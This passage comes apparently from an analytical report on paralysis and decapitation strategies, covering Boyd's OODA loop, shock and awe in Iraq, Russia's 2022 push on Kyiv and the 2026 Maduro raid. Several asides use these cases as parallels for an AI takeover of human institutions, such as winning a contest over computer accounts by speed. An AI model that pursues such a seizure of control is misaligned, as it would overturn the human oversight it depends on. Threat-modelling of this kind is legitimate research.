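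Robinson lists other causes that had little to do with decision speed. Some MiGs went into spins at very high speed and crashed without a Sabre firing at them. American pilots also waited above Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. According to one Russian historian, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses this way between January and August 1952. The MiG pilots' main job was to stop American bombers, so they often avoided the Sabres.

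When an earlier critic raised the Korean figures, Boyd replied that the loop came from his work on test flights of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, in the 1970s. If so, the weaker Korean figures undermine an example he used, but not the basis of his theory. Still, he made Korea his leading example in a 1978 briefing, and his followers repeated the ten-to-one ratio for decades.

A defender of Boyd could also say that training and experience are part of orientation, so the elite Soviet pilots had better loops. But if the loop also includes eyesight, cockpit design and nerve, the theory can explain any result, and saying that the winner had the faster loop adds little to saying that he won.

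Robinson also points out that most air combat ends too quickly for repeated cycles to matter. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot with 352 official kills, avoided turning fights. He looked for an enemy he could surprise, attacked once from very close, and broke away. He believed that 80 percent of his victims never knew he was there. In Vietnam, about the same share of airmen who lost in air combat either didn't see the other aircraft or had no time to respond, so they lost before they could become confused. A country usually survives the first attack, though, so later cycles could matter more in a war than in a dogfight.

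### Whether the theory is vague or misread

Boyd caused some of the confusion about the loop. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was talking about operating inside the loop by the mid-1970s but did not write down what the loop was. As late as 1989 he described it as four steps in a row.

Armed Forces Journal replies that critics attack this simple circle and ignore the later sketch, in which one step can begin before the previous one ends. That reply fairly reflects Boyd's final view. But he taught the simple circle for most of his career, and the later version makes his most famous advice less clear. If all four steps run at once, it is hard to say when a cycle ends or whether one side has completed more cycles than the other.

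Another defense is that Boyd never thought speed was enough. In a foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), Boyd's biographer Grant Hammond says that people have widely misread the loop as a way to win by speeding up. Boyd also wanted variety, initiative, and harmony among a force's efforts. His slides support Hammond, since Boyd warns in them that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative confuse one's own side. Brown, who transcribed recordings of the briefings for the book, complains that other writers attribute claims to Boyd on thin evidence.

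The charge that Boyd got his history wrong is harder to answer. *The Blind Strategist*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Robinson's 2021 book of the same name, summarizes his case that Boyd's historical research was flawed and led him to poor conclusions. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, by Greenwood and Hoffman, defends Boyd but concedes that he was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases showed some bias. They call it "facile and hyperbolic" to blame his ideas for the disasters in Iraq and Afghanistan.

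Bad examples don't make Boyd's theory false, but they leave it with less support, because they were supposed to show that getting inside an enemy's loop causes collapse. Besides Korea, "Patterns of Conflict" cites an Israeli raid in 1976 and the fall of France in 1940, where a misplaced reserve probably mattered as much as slow command. It is close to common sense that an enemy acting on old information will make mistakes. There is much weaker evidence for Boyd's stronger claim that these mistakes build up into paralysis.

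### When faster decisions help

Even if Boyd was right about confusion, faster decisions may not make the whole loop much faster. Suppose a general needs six hours to decide where to send a division, and the division needs 48 hours to get there. Deciding instantly would shorten the cycle from 54 hours to 48, or by 11 percent. Against an enemy who moves at the same speed and still takes six hours to decide, the general would complete nine cycles for every eight of the enemy's, whereas the faster side at the river completed three for every one.

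The saving from instant decisions is the deciding time divided by the length of the whole cycle. It therefore depends heavily on how long the action takes, as these made-up cases show:

| Action | Time to decide | Time to act | Saving from instant decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a division by road | 6 hours | 48 hours | 11 percent |
| Send aircraft to a target | 6 hours | 2 hours | 75 percent |
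| Cut off a computer from a network | 6 hours | 1 minute | More than 99 percent |

Faster decisions matter most where action is fast, as in computer networks, and least where it requires moving people, fuel or machinery. AI that helps officers choose targets shortens the first part of the cycle, but aircraft still have to fly to those targets. An AI's speed would likewise give it a bigger advantage over human institutions in a contest over computer accounts than in one over territory.

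Saving a little time on a decision can still change the outcome when the timing is close, as it might have for the French counterattack at Sedan in 1940. A general who decides quickly can also redirect a division already on the road. But haste is risky when movement is slow, because a division sent to the wrong place may need another two days to get back.

Fadok adds that an enemy may be able to refuse a fast contest, as a basketball team that can't run with its opponents can hold the ball and slow the game down. In 1938 Mao Zedong, the Chinese Communist leader, argued that China was too weak to beat Japan quickly, so it should survive and wear down Japan's advantage over time. Fadok credits this strategy with success against Japan, and later against France and the United States in Vietnam. Vietnam is the better example, since other countries did much to defeat Japan. The strategy requires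 room to retreat and a willingness to bear heavy losses, which a small country may not have.

At the highest level, faster decisions may not be the right goal. Greenwood and Hoffman argue that strategy depends more on understanding the right problem than on deciding quickly, and that commanders, staffs and allies have to work out together what that problem is.

### Paralysis by false information

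An attacker can also cause paralysis without being fast. Boyd listed rapidity alongside deception, ambiguity, uncertainty and mistrust as sources of friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that makes action in war difficult. He also advised attackers to distort what the enemy observes.

Suppose a city dispatch center has 20 crews and receives 20 real calls in an hour, and a gang floods it with 180 false ones. If the dispatchers can't tell the calls apart and send each crew to one at random, on average only two crews will reach a real emergency. Deciding instantly would not help, because the dispatchers would be choosing from the same 200 calls.

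The dispatchers could check each call before sending anyone. If a check takes three minutes, five dispatchers can handle 100 calls an hour. With 200 coming in, the backlog grows by 100 every hour, and people with real emergencies wait longer and longer. The gang has slowed the center's loop without making any quick decisions of its own.

This kind of paralysis can end suddenly. If the dispatchers give every hospital and police station a number that the gang doesn't know, their calls will get through immediately, even while the gang is still flooding the old number.

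## Shock and awe and the 2003 invasion of Iraq

In 1996 Harlan Ullman, a former US Navy officer, and James Wade, a former Pentagon official, proposed overwhelming the minds of a country's leaders with false information and destruction too sudden for them to take in. They called the doctrine rapid dominance, but it became famous under the title of their book, *Shock and Awe*. Four retired commanders worked on it with them, including Charles Horner, who had run the 1991 air campaign against Iraq.

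### Ullman and Wade's doctrine

As Ullman and Wade (1996), in *Shock and Awe*, describe it, the attacker aims to "so overload an adversary's perceptions and understanding of events" that the enemy can't resist. They set four requirements:

- Knowledge: the attacker understands the enemy's culture and thinking, as well as where its forces are.
- Rapidity: the attacker moves before the enemy can react.
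- Brilliance in execution: the attacker's troops are exceptionally skilled, and even junior soldiers can direct the use of force.
- Control of the environment: the attacker decides what the enemy sees and hears, for instance by making a few small warships look like a large fleet.

The requirements for shock and awe are very demanding. Ullman and Wade call for "near total or absolute" knowledge, and they admit that nobody can guarantee brilliance in a military force. Knowledge is probably the hardest to get, because satellite images can show how many tanks a country has but not what would make its ruler give up.

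The book promises nine historical models of shock and awe and then describes ten. Ullman and Wade are frank about the flaws of each, as in these six:

| Model | How it overwhelms the enemy | Flaw the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Instant destruction beyond comprehension | Ordinary weapons may not achieve it at an acceptable human cost |
| Massive bombardment | Exhaustion under repeated attack | It takes a long time, and it failed in Europe in the Second World War |
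| Blitzkrieg | A narrow breakthrough that causes panic in the rear | It needs great skill or an incompetent enemy |
| Sun Tzu, who in legend beheaded two royal concubines to make the rest obey | Brutal treatment of a few people frightens the others | American leaders may never approve such ruthlessness |
| Special forces with stun grenades | Loss of the senses | Doing this to a large area may require a nuclear explosion |
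| Haitian rebels who marched the same few battalions past French visitors again and again | A bluff | The enemy may call it |

Hiroshima is the most important example in Ullman and Wade's argument, because they wanted to produce the same psychological effect without nuclear weapons. They thought Japan surrendered because its people could not comprehend how one airplane could cause so much destruction. If the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender, the doctrine loses its main example.

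*Shock and Awe* also starts from a mistaken view of the 1991 war. It states that massive attacks destroyed Saddam Hussein's command and control, although the bombing only disrupted it. It then describes a repeat of the war twenty years later, in which the attacker would shut down Iraq's infrastructure, commerce and flow of information all at once and win in days or perhaps hours. In 1991 the United States had needed six months and 500,000 troops.

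Ullman and Wade took the persistence condition seriously. They thought an enemy with time to recover between attacks may absorb them, gain confidence and change its tactics, as they believed Germany and North Vietnam had done. If shock failed, they expected ground troops to occupy the country.

### Five rings and effects-based operations

John Warden preferred physical targets, whereas Ullman and Wade made the enemy's mind the main target. For example, Warden would usually leave an army barracks alone, since soldiers belong to the outermost of his five rings, but Ullman might bomb it on the first night to frighten every other garrison.

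In effects-based operations, officers choose targets by the change they expect in the enemy's behavior instead of the damage done. For example, a planner who wants a radar switched off for one night could destroy it, or could bomb a neighboring radar so that the first radar's crew turns theirs off in fear. Either would count as a success. Effects-based operations can seek an effect as modest as this, whereas shock and awe seeks one enormous effect.

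People often confused shock and awe with effects-based operations. In 2003 Ullman told a newspaper that the British phrase for his idea, effects-based operations, was "much better." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Happened to Shock and Awe?* (2003) points out that the US Air Force was already using effects-based operations before his book appeared.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command ran a war game to test new ways of fighting. According to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, the game cost $250 million and set an American force, Blue, against Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) says that the setting was Iran but that Red's regime acted more like Iraq's.

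Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He assumed that Blue would intercept or jam electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft. His forces struck first, attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated Blue's naval battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

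The organizers restored the sunken ships and continued under tighter rules, and Blue won. Van Riper complained in an *Army Times* report, quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), that the game was "almost entirely scripted." In an interview reproduced in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), he said he was even angrier that the military was giving its operational forces an idea it had never truly validated.

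Defenders of the rerun argued that stopping on the first day would have wasted weeks of an expensive experiment with 13,500 participants. That is a good reason to restore the ships, but it doesn't justify restricting what Red could do afterwards. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Joint Forces Command's own review acknowledged that the command had limited free play so that Blue would win.

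A simulation can't show how many real ships would have sunk. Couriers also work better for a single planned attack than for a battle in which orders change every hour. Still, Red had replaced its vulnerable communications before the fighting began, so Blue gained little from being able to attack them. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* reports that Van Riper later used the game as a warning about effects-based operations.

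### The opening of the 2003 war

In March 2003 a US-led Coalition invaded Iraq to overthrow Saddam, wrongly believing he had weapons of mass destruction. Ullman had no direct part in planning the war, but he explained his doctrine on television that January. He said the attackers would cut off Baghdad's power and water, and that within two to five days the Iraqis would be "physically, emotionally, and psychologically exhausted." Newspapers reported that the Coalition would use 3,000 guided weapons in the first 48 hours.

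The full air campaign began on 21 March with about 1,000 strike flights. Baghdad still had electricity the next morning because the Pentagon had ruled out destroying civilian infrastructure. Over the first four days the Coalition used roughly 500 guided weapons a day, a third of the rate reported in the newspapers, and the government did not surrender.

The ground invasion surprised Iraqi leaders more than the bombing did. They remembered 1991 and expected weeks of bombing first, but Coalition troops attacked at the same time as the aircraft. The US Army's 3rd Infantry Division and the 1st Marine Division drove north, bypassing most of the southern cities. Baghdad fell on 9 April, about three weeks after the war began.

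### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The war had opened a day before the main air campaign with an attempt to kill Saddam. Acting on a tip, the United States hit a property called Dora Farm with four 2,000-pound bombs and up to forty cruise missiles. The strike killed one civilian and wounded fourteen. Saddam had reportedly not been there since 1995. He went to a safe house, wrote a speech by hand because he had no staff with him, and read it on television in large glasses that Iraqis had never seen him wear.

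*Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target*, counts 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. The four strikes it examines most closely killed 42 civilians. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 most-wanted Iraqis were dead or in custody, all of them caught or killed after major combat ended.

The bombs were often more accurate than the intelligence used to aim them. American intelligence traced some leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within 100 meters. The bombs used on a house in Baghdad's Mansur district on 7 April had a published accuracy of 13 meters, meaning that about half should land within that distance of the aim point. A bomb could therefore hit its aim point and still miss the person on the phone. The Mansur strike came 45 minutes after a tip and killed an estimated 18 civilians.

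The precautions Saddam took against being hunted kept him alive, but they also made it much harder for him to follow the fighting or send orders. He slept in ordinary houses instead of bunkers. When he wanted to see a minister, guards collected the minister in a car with curtained windows and changed cars on the way to hide the destination. Nobody could bring a phone or even a watch.

### Bombing or distrust?

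The best source on the Iraqi side is United States Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). A team led by Kevin Woods spent two years interviewing Iraqi officials and reading captured documents. The defeated generals had an incentive to blame Saddam or unstoppable aircraft instead of themselves, but the documents support much of what they said.

Saddam thought a coup by his own officers was a greater danger than an American invasion. He restricted training, troop movements and even social contact between senior commanders. He also created several rival armed forces so that no single one could overthrow him.

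In December 2002, Saddam Hussein replaced years of planning with a simple scheme to defend Baghdad in rings. According to one division commander, the officers who had to carry it out could take notes but could not have a copy. General Raad Hamdani, whose Republican Guard corps defended the southern approaches to Baghdad, kept asking which plan he was supposed to follow. When he moved his troops out of their barracks, a security official reported him for acting without permission. He later said that the Guard treated moving a single tank outside its barracks as "a crime."

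People who brought Saddam bad news risked severe punishment, so officials sent him good news. On 21 March, headquarters in the south reported that the 11th Infantry Division had counterattacked and destroyed six tanks, when most of the division's soldiers had already left. The information minister, who announced Iraqi victories on television while American troops approached Baghdad, was largely repeating what the leadership believed.

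Coalition operations added to the confusion. On the first day, attacks destroyed or cut off at least 34 Iraqi observation posts, many near Jordan, and special forces crossed the border there. Saddam became convinced that the main invasion was coming from the west. As the 3rd Infantry Division prepared to push through the Karbala Gap, the last good defensive position southwest of Baghdad, he tried to turn his forces toward Jordan. Coalition aircraft hit many of the units that moved.

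The bombing had its greatest effect on ordinary soldiers. The Al-Nida Division was the best equipped in Iraq and never fought American ground troops. Its commander began the war with 13,000 men and had fewer than 1,000 by the time he reached his positions in Baghdad. He got about 50 of his more than 500 armored vehicles across the river into the city. One air attack hit an artillery battalion's guns, crews and ammunition at the same moment, although the commander had hidden them in three separate places. Soldiers who saw such attacks believed the leaflets telling them to go home.

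The Al-Nida Division lost most of its men through fear, which was the effect Ullman and Wade had hoped for. But fear did not work on everyone. Members of the Fedayeen Saddam, a lightly armed militia, charged American tanks in pickup trucks and died by the thousands. The comparison is imperfect because they had not spent weeks under the same bombing as the division, but they had seen plenty of American firepower by the time they charged.

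Saddam's distrust seems to have disabled the Iraqi leadership, while the bombing disabled much of the army. The planning failures came before the bombing. False reports kept reaching Baghdad during the war, so communications still worked at least some of the time, and better communications would only have delivered more false reports. The bombing added to the leadership's problems by forcing leaders to hide and commanders to deliver messages in person.

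Woods's team doubts that a better plan would have saved Saddam, because the Coalition was so much stronger. A ruler who trusted his generals would probably have lost more slowly and killed more of the invaders. Saddam himself caused much of the paralysis in Baghdad, so a similar attack might achieve much less against a government whose officers can plan together and report bad news.

### Ullman's reply

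When Saddam's government did not give up at once, commentators declared that shock and awe had failed. Ullman replied that the Coalition had never tried it. He called the announced campaign "largely PR." He had wanted nonstop pressure from every direction, beginning with the Republican Guard and the institutions that kept Saddam in power. The campaign he saw looked to him like the work of air-power theorists who "start at the center" and work outward. He also said that the strike on Dora Farm had started the war before all the forces were ready, and that commanders had then paused to see whether Iraqi generals would quit. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the Coalition's commander, Tommy Franks, denied that there was a pause.

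Ullman is right that the 2003 campaign was milder than the one he proposed. But if nobody carried out his doctrine, the quick victory doesn't support it either. A full test would have meant cutting off power and water to a city of several million people, with the same danger to civilians as in 1991.

He also suggested that Saddam might have quit within a week or two if he had known his army no longer existed. The Coalition wrecked much of the Republican Guard within about two weeks, but Saddam was hearing that his forces were winning, so the losses could not frighten him into quitting.

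### A collapse with nobody left to surrender

The regime collapsed town by town. In early April the party leaders in the southern town of Samawah disappeared, and even their guards didn't know where they had gone. Mobs were looting by the next morning. Yahya Al-Ani, a general in the town, escaped to another city, where the Defense Ministry told him to organize an impenetrable defense. Two days later the ministry ordered him back to Baghdad to run the military academy, although American troops were almost in the capital.

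Saddam went into hiding, and no Iraqi leader signed a surrender. Unlike in Japan in 1945, no one was left who could keep the ministries open or order the troops to stop fighting, so the Coalition had to govern the country itself, which it was poorly prepared to do. *Improvisation Won't Do It*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes airmen who complain that Franks planned only for major combat and ignored the possibility of a bloody aftermath.

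Woods, Lacey and Murray (2006) found no national plan for a guerrilla war in the records they had reviewed for the Iraqi study. An insurgency grew anyway. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers had gone home, weapons were easy to find, and in May the occupation authorities formally disbanded the army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs. Smaller groups could still organize resistance after the Iraqi state no longer could, and some had never taken orders from Saddam. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, the great majority after Baghdad fell.

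### Lebanon and the rejection of effects-based operations

In July 2006 Israel went to war with Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia and political party in Lebanon. Israeli planners had adopted their own version of effects-based operations. Some believed that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilize an enemy, with little or no need for ground troops. They hoped to give Hezbollah a "cognitive perception of defeat." Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel during the 34-day war and was still firing when it ended.

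General James Mattis led the 1st Marine Division to Baghdad in 2003 and later took over Joint Forces Command. In 2008 he ordered its staff to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the method required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could get, and that nobody could predict how complex systems such as governments and societies would react. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to micromanage and obscured orders with jargon. According to one study he cited, thousands of Israeli officers could not understand the terminology in their orders.

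The war in Lebanon is less conclusive evidence than Mattis suggests. He concedes that the Israeli army performed poorly for several reasons, and an army with badly trained ground troops might have struggled under any doctrine.

He kept the method for what he called closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where he accepted that planners can usefully predict and measure effects. An engineer can work out which districts will go dark if a substation fails, but nobody can predict in the same way whether the people there will blame their government, rally to it or ignore the outage, and they may later change their minds.

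Supporters of the method objected that Mattis was attacking a distorted version. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original idea never required perfect intelligence or stopped junior officers from using their initiative. Some airmen thought it could have prevented the disaster in Iraq by making planners first decide what result they wanted and what it would take to achieve it. Franks's staff should certainly have asked who would govern Iraq after Saddam, but they didn't need a theory of effects to ask that, and a good answer would probably have required many more troops on the ground.

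## Toppling a government in one blow: Ukraine 2022 and Venezuela 2026

The Coalition took about three weeks to reach Baghdad in 2003, and by then Iraq's leaders had disappeared, leaving nobody to surrender. An attacker can try to avoid both problems by seizing a government within hours or days, while most of the state still works. Soldiers call this surprise seizure a *coup de main*.

In a coup de main, troops go straight for the capital and occupy the places from which people would organize resistance. They expect to arrive within days or hours, so they need to paralyze the defenders only briefly. A bombing campaign damages a country and relies on its leaders to give in or its army to collapse. Like a coup de main, an AI takeover would have to end with the attacker in control, which makes it a closer parallel than a bombing campaign.

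*The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) lists earlier Soviet and Russian uses of the method, including the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, an operation in Afghanistan in 1979 and the seizure of Crimea in 2014. The attackers often began by taking a large airfield, then flew in airborne troops to go after the political leadership. But in 1994 Russian columns drove into Grozny, the capital of the breakaway region of Chechnya, and the assault went badly.

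### Russia's plan for Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south. The best public evidence about its plan comes from two studies by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) covers the fighting. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) covers the spies and saboteurs. Both teams worked from captured Russian documents and had unusual access to Ukrainian officials. But Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and he and Danylyuk took part in wartime decisions. Much of the evidence is also secret, so outsiders can't check many of the figures.

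The Russians planned to block the approaches to Kyiv within 13 to 18 hours and to occupy the city within 72. By the tenth day, they expected their army to be hunting only scattered Ukrainian units. They hoped to be ready to annex the country by August.

Missiles would hit air defenses, headquarters, airfields and ammunition depots, but not power stations or railways, which Russia would need for the occupation. Special forces and airborne troops would capture the power stations, the central bank and parliament, while others killed or captured Ukraine's leaders. Pro-Russian members of parliament would then form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance in the name of saving lives. If a region kept fighting, the new authorities could cut off its electricity, water and money. John Warden would have disabled the power stations to paralyze the state, but the Russian planners wanted to control the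 electricity supply themselves.

### The recruited agents

In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, expanded a section of about two dozen people into a directorate of more than 200 to plan the occupation of Ukraine. Russia already had agents high up in the Ukrainian state, and the subordinates who carried out their instructions often had no idea that they were helping Russia. Ukraine's security service alleges that Russian military intelligence paid one member of parliament, Andriy Derkach, $3 million to $4 million a month to set up private security firms that would guide Russian troops into towns.

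Most agents did not have to fight. Officials in the middle of the hierarchy stopped answering messages or left their posts, which cut some local units off from Kyiv. Others urged local commanders to save lives by not resisting. President Volodymyr Zelensky also received proposals from within the bureaucracy, including advice to leave Kyiv. Watling and colleagues think these proposals were meant to keep the government busy making decisions.

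Russians also used social media to urge Ukrainians to report suspicious markings on buildings, and the police received more false reports than they could handle, much like the dispatch center that the gang floods with false calls. On the first day, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat also disrupted communications.

According to Watling and colleagues, Russia expected the "paralysis of the central Ukrainian apparatus" while isolated units surrendered one at a time, so it did not need the whole state to surrender. That is roughly what happened at the Chornobyl nuclear plant. The guards asked the plant's head of security for instructions, he advised them to surrender, and Russian troops took the plant within two hours without a fight.

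### Fixed and mobile air defenses

In the first 48 hours, Russia attacked about 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air-defense sites but only about 10 percent of its mobile ones. The Russians had mapped Ukraine's bases well, but they were slow to update their target lists. Some missiles hit places that the Ukrainian military had left years earlier. When the Russians spotted a mobile launcher in a new position, they apparently added that position to their lists without deleting the old one.

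Ukraine began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion, but it moved its aircraft and air-defense launchers only hours before. That was still early enough to protect them from missiles aimed at their bases.

But moving the launchers scattered them, and for about a day many of their crews could not coordinate with one another, even though the launchers were intact. In the first phase of the war, Ukraine shot down only 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles, compared with 40 to 60 percent in the next phase. So the Russians briefly paralyzed much of the air-defense network, although most of its mobile launchers survived.

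The Russians also misjudged the damage, because they tended to assume that any strike they had ordered had succeeded. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe how Ukrainians photographed the wreckage of bombed hangars, printed the pattern on sheets, cleared the rubble and parked aircraft under the sheets. The Russians had confirmed these hangars as destroyed, so they debated whether Ukraine was flying its fighters from underground.

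### The landing at Hostomel

Hostomel airport is 12 miles from the center of Kyiv, and its runway can take the largest transport planes. Russia planned to capture it with troops in helicopters and then fly in reinforcements. Most of the Ukrainian brigade based there had gone east, leaving about 200 soldiers, mostly new conscripts and support staff.

At about 11 a.m. on 24 February, roughly 34 helicopters carrying 200 to 300 Russian soldiers approached the airport. One defender shot down an attack helicopter with a shoulder-fired missile, which encouraged the others. The defenders withdrew when they ran short of ammunition, and the Russians held the airport by about 1 p.m. Collins and colleagues put Russia's losses at six or seven helicopters, while Zabrodskyi and colleagues mention only two shot down at the airport.

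Eighteen transport planes carrying about 1,000 more soldiers appear to have been on their way when the Russians called off the flight. It isn't clear why. Ukrainian artillery may have made the runway unusable, or the Russians may have feared losing the planes. That evening Ukrainian troops counterattacked and drove the Russians into the woods. The Ukrainians then withdrew because Russian armor was approaching, and cratered the runway as they left. Russian ground troops took the airport the next day, but no transport planes could land.

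Kyiv had more than three million people before the war, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even if all the reinforcements had arrived, the Russians would have had only about 1,300 soldiers at nearby Hostomel, or one for every 2,300 residents. They might have seized a few government buildings, but to hold the city they needed the ground columns to arrive soon afterwards or the government to have already given up.

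### Why the plan failed

Russia did surprise Ukrainian commanders, who expected the main attack in the east and kept about half of their maneuver forces there. On the main route to Kyiv from the north, Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainians 12 to 1.

But to keep the invasion secret, Russia told most of its units about it no more than 24 hours in advance. They set off short of fuel, food and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers arrived in towns with their weapons unloaded. Some asked residents where they were, and Ukrainian artillery fired on them once their position was known.

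The Russian command then suffered much of the confusion it had planned for the Ukrainians. Columns crowded onto the same roads, and senior officers did not know where their units were. In March, most radio messages between Russian brigades and battalions were about location, and only 10 to 20 percent about directing the fighting. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe a "paralysis in command decisions" that eased only toward the end of the month, when senior officers went forward to see the situation for themselves.

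Many Ukrainian units were out of position too, because their orders to redeploy had come only about seven hours before the invasion. But they didn't need detailed instructions to know they should attack a Russian column on the road. The 1st Tank Brigade, surrounded near Chernihiv, kept fighting in the forests at ranges of 100 to 200 meters. Ukrainian soldiers had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, and their junior officers had spent years planning for a larger attack. Two artillery brigades near Kyiv did much to stop the advance, so the defense depended on firepower as well as initiative.

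Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and on the first afternoon he announced that Ukrainian troops had blocked the landing force at Hostomel and had orders to destroy it. The next evening he filmed himself in the street outside his offices with his senior officials. Officials who were wondering whether to abandon their posts could see that the government still existed. Nobody can measure how much this mattered, and many units would probably have fought on without him. Ukraine's security service also found and destroyed the groups that Russia had sent into Kyiv to attack the leadership.

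Most of Russia's agents were of little use once its troops were late. Many had worked for money, or without knowing whom they were working for. A smuggler who had carried packages across the border for cash might feel differently about the work when missiles were landing near his family. Some agents cut off contact and others waited to see who would win. Watling and colleagues think many would have collaborated if Russian soldiers had reached the cities on time. They add that senior Russian intelligence officials had recommended waiting until summer, because the political crisis the plan relied on had not happened.

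Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe the plan could have worked if the Russians had carried it out competently, and that it came closer to success than most people realize. Russia's rapid capture of Kherson and Melitopol in the south, with little fighting, supports this view. But to invade competently, Russia would have had to brief tens of thousands of soldiers well in advance, and some of them would surely have talked. Ukrainian intelligence had doubted the threat to Kyiv partly because it could hear that the Russian soldiers north of the city did not expect a war. Better preparation would therefore have made the invasion less of a surprise.

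The Russians had no alternative plan. They spent a month trying to break through in the suburbs while Ukraine mobilized reservists, blew up bridges and flooded the Irpin valley. By 6 April the Russians had left the Kyiv region.

### The later attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid

Russia had spared the power stations because it expected to own them within days. In October 2022, with no quick victory in sight, it began large missile and drone attacks on the electricity grid. It repeated them in later winters, including that of 2025–26, and left millions of people without light or heat for hours or days at a time. Ukraine's government and army kept working throughout. Engineers repaired what they could between attacks, neighboring countries supplied some electricity, and essential services used generators. The attacks have caused great hardship, but they are much more like wearing down an economy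 than suddenly paralyzing a state.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. More than 150 aircraft took part, flying from 20 bases on land and at sea. By then, the United States had more than 15,000 military personnel in the region.

*Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Boston Globe, reports that the CIA put a team in Venezuela in August and had a source close to Maduro, and that the soldiers practiced in a model of his safe house. According to Fortune (2026), they reached his compound at 2:01 a.m. Caracas time and were back over the sea less than two and a half hours later. President Donald Trump said Maduro tried to shut himself in a steel-reinforced room but could not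 close the door in time.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, studied satellite images of four of the sites the Americans attacked. Its report, *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, concludes that American aircraft opened a corridor for the helicopters instead of destroying the whole air-defense system. They hit missile launchers at an air base, a port and probably an airport, and left many other air-defense sites alone. Inside Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was living, they wrecked what was probably the depot of an armored unit that could have overrun the lightly armed raiders. They did not strike the main military headquarters or the navy's ships.

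Venezuelan commanders reacted too late to stop the helicopters. CSIS attributes the delay to electronic jamming and possibly cyberattacks, but also to years of neglect, corruption and low morale. The raid killed about 75 people, including at least two civilians and 32 Cubans who were guarding Maduro. About half a dozen American soldiers were injured, and none died.

### What caused the blackout

Parts of Caracas lost power during the raid. In *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026), a transcript published by Senate Democrats, Trump says the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have." People briefed on the operation told The New York Times that a cyberoperation had cut the power. According to the Latin Times's summary of a later New York Times report, officials said the United States had also been able to restore the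 power quickly. Most residents lost power only briefly, but some neighborhoods near the base had none for up to 36 hours.

RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* urges caution about the cause. A single dam supplies 70 to 80 percent of Venezuela's electricity, and the poorly maintained grid had been failing for years. When a blackout hit at least 18 states in 2019, Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack, but most experts blamed a fire that had destroyed transmission lines. In such a fragile system, outsiders can't easily tell an attack from a breakdown, or a sophisticated attack from a simple one.

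The published accounts also conflict on what caused the blackout. RUSI says it involved graphite bombs, which are designed to disable electrical grids, and possibly cyberattacks. CSIS found no strikes on the electricity network, but did find the burning remains of what was probably a backup power plant at Fort Tiuna. A cyberattack is plausible because several officials described one, though they spoke anonymously and their government had an interest in advertising its abilities. The 36-hour outages near the base fit physical damage better than a cyberattack that the Americans could switch off at will.

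The answer matters less to the raid than the publicity suggests. The Americans had to keep the air defenses from detecting the helicopters, and they could jam or bomb those defenses whether or not the city had power.

### The government that stayed

Hours after the raid, Trump announced that the United States would "run the country" until a transition. But the American force had left, and Maduro's government was still in place. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president, and his defense and interior ministers remained powerful. By 4 January someone had parked aircraft and a truck across the runway at La Carlota air base to stop more Americans from landing, which a paralyzed military could not have done.

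The new leaders began to bargain. On 6 January Trump said Venezuela would hand over up to 50 million barrels of oil for sale at the market price, while the state oil company said it was still negotiating. Trump warned that Rodríguez would pay "a very big price" if she did not do what he considered right, and said a second, larger wave of attacks was ready. By the end of the month, Maduro and his wife were facing drug-trafficking and other charges in the United States (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth Touts Deterrent Effect of Venezuela Raid During First 2026 Cabinet Meeting*).

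The United States had removed a leader, but it had neither disabled the Venezuelan state nor taken control of it. In Pape's terms, it went on to coerce a government that could still make decisions. CSIS suggests that the Americans spared the military's headquarters because they already planned to work through that government and needed the army to keep order. The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, later in 2026 also did not by itself give the attacker control of the state.

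### The two cases on the four conditions

| Condition | Ukraine, 2022 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
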